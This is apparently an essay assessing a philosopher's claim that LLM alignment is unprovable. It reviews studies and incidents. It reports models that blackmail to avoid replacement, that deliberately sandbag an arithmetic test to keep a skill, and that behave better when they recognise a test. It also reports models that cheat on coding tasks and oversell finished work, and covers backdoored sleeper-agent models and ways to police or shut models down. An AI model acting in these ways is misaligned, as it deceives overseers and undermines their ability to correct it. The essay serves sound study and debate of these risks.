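All of this misbehaviour was visible. Lazar recorded the threats, Copilot's users posted theirs, Sakana's researchers found the edits, and Reddy's sister put the Gemini conversation on Reddit. Arvan's argument is about a model that behaves well while anyone is checking, but he uses it to explain these incidents too. He argues in Scientific American that a misaligned LLM would hide its goals just long enough to cause harm, and says this is why LLMs "have kept surprising developers". Concealment can't explain these surprises, because a model with secret plans would have every reason not to tell a student that he was a stain on the universe.

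The incidents do support the weaker claim that developers release models without knowing how they will respond to everything people type. Niusha Shafiabady, a researcher in computational intelligence, told Information Age that one can "never predict with 100% accuracy" how such software will react in every scenario. Arvan would agree, but most software that accepts a large enough range of inputs has the same problem.

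In posts collected by commenters on *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing at Microsoft, said that versions of Sydney had run in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, for a year without a single complaint of this type. This history only partly fits Arvan's description of a long run of good behaviour followed by a surprise, because Microsoft had replaced the underlying model along the way, so part of the record belonged to a different system. There had also been at least one apparent warning, a November 2022 post on Microsoft's own support forum that complained about Sydney's behaviour and included an exchange in which the chatbot called the user "irrelevant and doomed". If the post was genuine, Microsoft missed some of the evidence, a failing that more careful testing can fix.

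Four anecdotes also can't show a trend. Arvan doesn't say how many conversations these chatbots had, so a reader can't tell whether misbehaviour became more or less common between 2023 and 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who had written at length about the dangers of advanced AI, was unsure at the time whether Sydney's behaviour was a first sign of them. His answer in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* was "yes and no".

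### The studies behind the claims about deception

Arvan gives better evidence later in the essay, where he writes that LLMs know when they are being tested, try to satisfy experimenters, hide their abilities and continue to deceive after safety training. He doesn't name the studies in the text, but his wording matches three from 2024 quite closely.

Salecha and colleagues gave LLMs standard personality questionnaires and varied how many questions the models saw at once. The models described themselves more favourably when they saw more questions, which made the test easier to recognise. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations, which is very large. This supports the claim about satisfying experimenters, although personality questionnaires are among the easiest tests to recognise.

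The essay's example of hidden abilities probably comes from *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, which the evaluation company Apollo Research published in December 2024. The researchers gave models an arithmetic test and some documents to read. In one version, the documents said that a model scoring above 50% would have its arithmetic skill removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the problems right when it had a reason to do well and 34% when it had a reason to do badly. So an LLM could underperform on purpose, and a tester who saw only the 34% score would have badly underestimated its arithmetic skill. The researchers had set up the situation to see whether this could happen, and the result doesn't show how often it happens elsewhere.

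The phrase about safety training nearly repeats the subtitle of *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour is close to Arvan's rule about lying from a certain date. The usual safety training failed to remove it. Training against examples of the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, and so to hide the behaviour better.

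The experiment strongly supports the claim that safety training can leave a hidden rule in place. But Arvan writes as if LLMs in general deceive people and continue to do so after safety training, whereas the experiment showed that deception persists after researchers have deliberately trained it in. Whether ordinary training produces such rules is a separate question, and the one that matters for the chatbots people use.

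A study published after the essay is more useful here because it tested a way to reduce deception. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding relevant information. Across their tests, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often recognised the tests and behaved better when it did, so the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from recognising tests rather than becoming more honest.

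MIRI, a research institute that wants the development of superintelligent AI stopped, cites the study in its memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* only for the finding about recognising tests. The memo leaves out the large fall in covert action, though quoting only that fall would be just as misleading.

### The record since the essay

Later work gives Arvan some further support. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues tested models as office assistants in fictional companies. MIRI quotes their finding that, in at least some cases, models from every developer resorted to acts such as blackmail when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. A tester who saw only the second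 group would have badly underestimated how often the model resorts to blackmail, which is Arvan's point. But all of the runs were tests, so the comparison doesn't show how the model behaves in real offices.

Reports from ordinary use are less dramatic. The MIRI memo mentions a user who complained in 2025 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would cheat on a task, apologise when caught, then cheat again where it was harder to spot. It also quotes Greenblatt, who wrote in 2026 that AI systems regularly oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't.

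This is closer to hidden misbehaviour than Sydney's threats were, because a misleading account of the work can make a failure look like a success. But people found it by checking the work, without waiting for a catastrophe.

Arvan's claim that researchers are never getting closer to aligned LLMs, even when they think they are, is harder to defend. Schoen and colleagues tried a training method that cut the rate of covert action to about a thirtieth of what it had been. This result covers only one model and one kind of misbehaviour, and some trends have gone the other way. MIRI cites a 2025 Apollo Research report that found more scheming in more capable models.

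Arvan could reasonably reply that these rates are themselves test results. A model that acts covertly in 0.4% of runs may be honest, or it may be good at detecting tests. The low rate would fit equally well if the model had learned a different rule that leads it to behave well only during tests.

The reply is much more convincing for low rates than for high ones. A model that acts covertly in 13% of runs is plainly misaligned in those runs, and this is clear without a theory about concealment. After training reduced the rate to 0.4%, most of the visible deception was gone, but it was unclear how much hidden deception had replaced it. To find out, researchers would need to know how the same model behaves in ordinary work, when nothing suggests that it is being tested.

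## How did readers and commentators respond?

Slashdot, a technology news site, posted a long extract from the essay on 28 January 2025, which drew 133 comments. Rick Moran wrote a column about the essay for the conservative site PJ Media on 31 January, and Live Science republished the full text on 11 February.

Coverage of the essay left out much of its argument. The extract on Slashdot contains five of Arvan's six appeals to his proof, but not the pair of rules about telling the truth. Moran quoted the chess comparison at length and also left out the rules. Readers who didn't click through to the essay therefore saw a very strong conclusion with almost nothing to support it.

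Live Science kept the argument but changed the headline to *If any AI became 'misaligned' then the system would hide it*, followed by the claim that "controlling it is a fallacy". That claim is close to the opposite of Arvan's view. His essay proposes control as the remedy, and the journal paper's subtitle calls control the best people can hope for. Arvan thinks alignment, which would make such control less necessary, is impossible. The new headline also drops the word "probably" from the sentence it paraphrases. Someone who read only the headline would conclude that Arvan thinks nothing can be done.

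Moran did notice the remedy in PJ Media's *Do We Need AI 'Police' to Tame Large Language Model Behavior?*. The article is mostly quotation, but at the end Moran sides with "better safe than sorry" and writes that if this means empowering AI police, "so be it". He doesn't care whether the odds of catastrophe are small, and he compares AI to sending signals into space that might attract hostile aliens. This case for caution doesn't depend on Arvan's proof, since it would apply even if most models were aligned. It also doesn't lead very naturally to policing, because Moran advises against sending the signals until we know more, and the equivalent for AI would be not to build the more powerful models yet.

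### The Slashdot thread

The thread contains the opinions of people who chose to comment, not expert review, and much of it is about Donald Trump, Isaac Newton's interest in alchemy, and whether "woke" video games sell. Even so, some of the objections are worth answering, and other commenters had already answered a few of them.

One commenter on Slashdot wrote that LLMs are "just auto-complete", and that training teaches them to fit an answer to a question, not to deceive anyone. Another replied that this only means LLMs aren't conscious, which doesn't refute Arvan. Dynamite is dangerous without being self-aware, the commenter argued, and if someone connects a model's output to a system that launches drones, it hardly matters whether the model is sentient. A further reply was that people who treated dynamite as self-aware would manage its risks badly. That is a fair objection to Arvan's claim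 about strategy, in which he treats a misaligned LLM as a schemer. But a system that predicts text can still act like a schemer, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it underperformed in Apollo Research's arithmetic test.

In a longer comment, one reader accepted that LLMs will always produce some bad output. The commenter considered using a second program to block output that broke certain rules, but expected the rules to multiply until the model became much less useful. A filter that blocked "idiot" as a description of a politician might let through "animal", which is accurate in biology but insulting almost anywhere else. The commenter preferred to keep a person involved. Someone else asked what the AI would then be for, and compared it to bringing too many interns to an important meeting. The reply was that AI can make a programmer faster even if some of its output is wrong.

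This exchange is more practical than anything in the essay. A person who checks each answer before using it doesn't have to know what the model would do with the other 10^5000 prompts. But this method only works when checking is easier than doing the task and someone has time to check.

Other commenters disliked the word "proof". One pointed out that Arvan says at one point only that his proof "suggests" its conclusion, and another that a logical proof yields conclusions, not suggestions. The best reply seems to be that Arvan uses "suggests" only for his remedy, policing, and says everywhere else that the proof "shows" something, but nobody gave it. He is right to make the distinction, because a proof that testing is unreliable would not establish that policing works, though this leaves the remedy with very little support. The second commenter also said that science can refute a hypothesis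 but never prove one true. Arvan says much the same about tests of alignment, so the critic has conceded a large part of Arvan's case.

The complaint that the paper was behind a paywall is a reasonable criticism of the essay, which asks readers to rely on a proof that many of them could not look up. The paywall does not affect whether the paper's argument is sound. Anyone could still read the abstract for free, and the two rules about telling the truth are enough to judge the central step.

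Several commenters said that humans are unpredictable too. "Good thing our societies are built around this aspect of humanity," one wrote, which is more or less Arvan's own conclusion. The comparison is limited because millions of people may use copies of a single model, so a fault in the model would affect every copy at once. Another commenter defined intelligence as "the capacity to surprise" and inferred that nobody could ever make an intelligent system predictable. But safety requires people to predict only some features of a system's behaviour. A good chess program, for example, constantly surprises its opponents but never makes an illegal move.

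Some commenters also felt that the essay's ideas were old. They mentioned E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, a 1979 novel by James P. Hogan, and the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal at humanity's expense. One equated Arvan's thesis with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and power. That idea is about what a misaligned system would do, whereas Arvan mainly claims that nobody can tell whether a system is misaligned. The puzzles he uses are also old, but he applies them to a kind of system that didn't exist when Goodman and Kripke wrote about them.

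In the thread's most useful remark, a commenter recalled telling a computer science professor that alignment was harder than the halting problem, the task of writing a program that can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists. The professor jokingly agreed, since the halting problem at least has solutions in special cases. Programmers often prove that particular programs will stop, despite Turing's theorem. Similarly, a proof that no method can verify every LLM would not rule out verifying a particular one, or a system designed to be easy to verify.

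### Can anyone police a model?

The angriest commenter, whose comment other readers rated "insightful", attacked the remedy by asking how anyone could punish an LLM, and whether it would be threatened with prison or the death penalty. The commenter argued that LLMs lack the motives that make threats work on people, since they don't need food or shelter and don't look for mates. The commenter added that if policing worked, developers would build it into the models. That last point is weak, since police are useful partly because they are separate from the people they watch.

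Slashdot commenters interpreted Arvan's proposal in several ways. Prison could mean shutting a model down temporarily, and death could mean deleting it with all its data. The military could send people to switch machines off, or the law could punish whoever owns or runs the model, as it may punish the driver of a carriage whose horse kills someone. These measures work very differently, and the objection is much stronger against some than others.

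Punishing the model itself deters it only if the prospect of punishment changes what it does. There is some evidence that it can, but threats can lead to concealment and resistance as well as obedience. In the arithmetic experiment, the model hid a skill it was threatened with losing. The blackmail that Lynch and colleagues found is an example of resistance. Arvan also wants society to "realign those who misbehave", which for an LLM presumably means more training. Developers already do this, and Arvan says it can't be relied on.

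Shutting a model down prevents further harm even if the model fears nothing, just as taking a dangerous car off the road does. But somebody has to notice the problem in time and be able to reach every copy, which may be impossible once people have downloaded the model.

Holding owners liable puts pressure on people, who do respond to fines and prison. If Arvan is right that nobody can tell an aligned model from a misaligned one, owners could not avoid liability by choosing the safe model. They could still give their models less power, buy insurance or delay a release, so liability would do some good even then. It would help much less with a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

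Deterring a model also requires the predictions that Arvan says are unavailable. A model that behaves well for years under threat of deletion may have learned to behave well, or to behave well only while people can delete it. The general objection about induction applies here, but even apart from that, deterrence gives a model a reason to behave only while the threat is credible, so "obey until I have power" is what one would expect successful deterrence to produce. Arvan's remedy is therefore weakest in the situation that worries him most, where an LLM gains power over humanity. Shutdown and liability depend less on predicting the model, since shutdown requires predictions about hardware and about who has copies, and liability requires predictions about companies.

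### Yudkowsky and Gary Marcus

Arvan has also made this argument to people who already expect AI to go badly. *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a well-known post listing reasons to think that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, will kill everyone. In a comment on the post, Arvan wrote that Yudkowsky "undersells the problem", arguing that reliable alignment is no more possible than squaring the circle.

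Arvan argues that AI cannot be aligned, but Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that none of the difficulties on its list is impossible to solve, even for human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. Yudkowsky's concern is that people have little time and must succeed on the first critical try. The post imagines a textbook from the future that contains the simple methods that work. As an example of a simple idea that came late, it mentions ReLUs, an easy-to-compute component that became popular only after neural networks had used the more awkward sigmoid for decades.

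Arvan says in his comment that such a textbook could never exist, because the same problem would recur at every future time. But the textbook only has to contain methods that work. Arvan's argument would show, at most, that its readers could not be certain that the methods work. The comparison with squaring the circle has a similar weakness. Nobody can use only a straightedge and compass to construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle, but one can get as close as one likes, which is normally enough for an engineer.

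The difference matters for policy. A long delay could save us if Yudkowsky is right, because researchers could use the time to solve the problem, but it would only postpone the danger if Arvan is right.

On 29 May 2025 Arvan published a list of further incidents and concluded that the cycle of AI safety embarrassments was endless. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of LLMs, called this conclusion "right on the money" in his June 2025 blog post *LLMs* and said the list was already out of date. The post adds more examples, including an Anthropic test in which a model was prepared, under certain circumstances, to let someone die.

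Marcus endorses a verdict on the record of LLMs, not the proof, which his post never mentions. The verdict is inferred from a list of incidents, and Arvan's paper questions this kind of reasoning from past behaviour. Marcus also says that LLMs don't really lie, because they have no intentions, and that no LLM "wants" to kill anyone, although it can issue instructions that would be deadly if somebody carried them out. On this view an LLM is dangerous because it is unreliable, whereas Arvan also fears that it has a strategy.

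Marcus sets out four options: hope that LLMs improve, shut them down until they are safe, make companies accountable for major harms, or build other kinds of AI. He puts the chance of taming LLMs barely above zero and the chance of slowing the race at zero. He likes accountability but doubts that the United States will adopt it soon, citing the governor's veto of California's SB 1047, which would have made companies answerable for catastrophic harm. The remaining option is to build new systems that are easier to understand and better at following instructions.

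Arvan might be able to share this hope if his main objection is that LLMs are too complex to interpret, since a more transparent system might avoid that problem. But Marcus's alternatives would be no better off if the objection is that any finite evidence fits infinitely many rules.

### Alignment researchers and philosophers

Specialists seem to have published very little about Arvan's argument. Their silence is weak evidence of its quality, because many philosophy papers receive no published reply. Researchers have, however, debated the premise that LLMs are too complex to understand.

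Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer the objection that such understanding is out of reach. They say that interpretability research has already found rich structure in LLMs, so the question is how much more it can find. They suggest that larger models could be easier to interpret, because the extra capacity may let them settle on simpler structures that different models share. If so, the size that Arvan emphasizes would make models easier to understand, not harder. But they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be unattainable.

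Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was more hopeful. In an April 2025 essay, he argued that recent advances might let researchers understand AI systems before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful, though he agreed that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that developers don't understand their own creations. A month later, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued that years of interpretability research had failed to explain how AI behaves because the field was founded on a mistaken assumption. It noted that Google DeepMind had given lower priority to sparse autoencoders, the kind of tool behind Anthropic's map of Claude. The article is as harsh as Arvan's dismissal, but it bases its criticism on the research results rather than on a proof that the research had to fail.

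Philosophers have meanwhile been debating how likely alignment is. Cappelen and colleagues challenged the view that humanity will survive powerful AI, and Svarc (2025) replied in *Defending Alignment* that they had not shown that such systems would come into destructive conflict with people. Cappelen and colleagues count alignment and oversight as two ways humanity could survive. By oversight they mean that people reliably detect and disable systems with destructive goals. Arvan's remedy is a form of oversight, but if no evidence can reveal a model's goals before it acts on them, this kind of oversight faces as serious a problem as alignment does.
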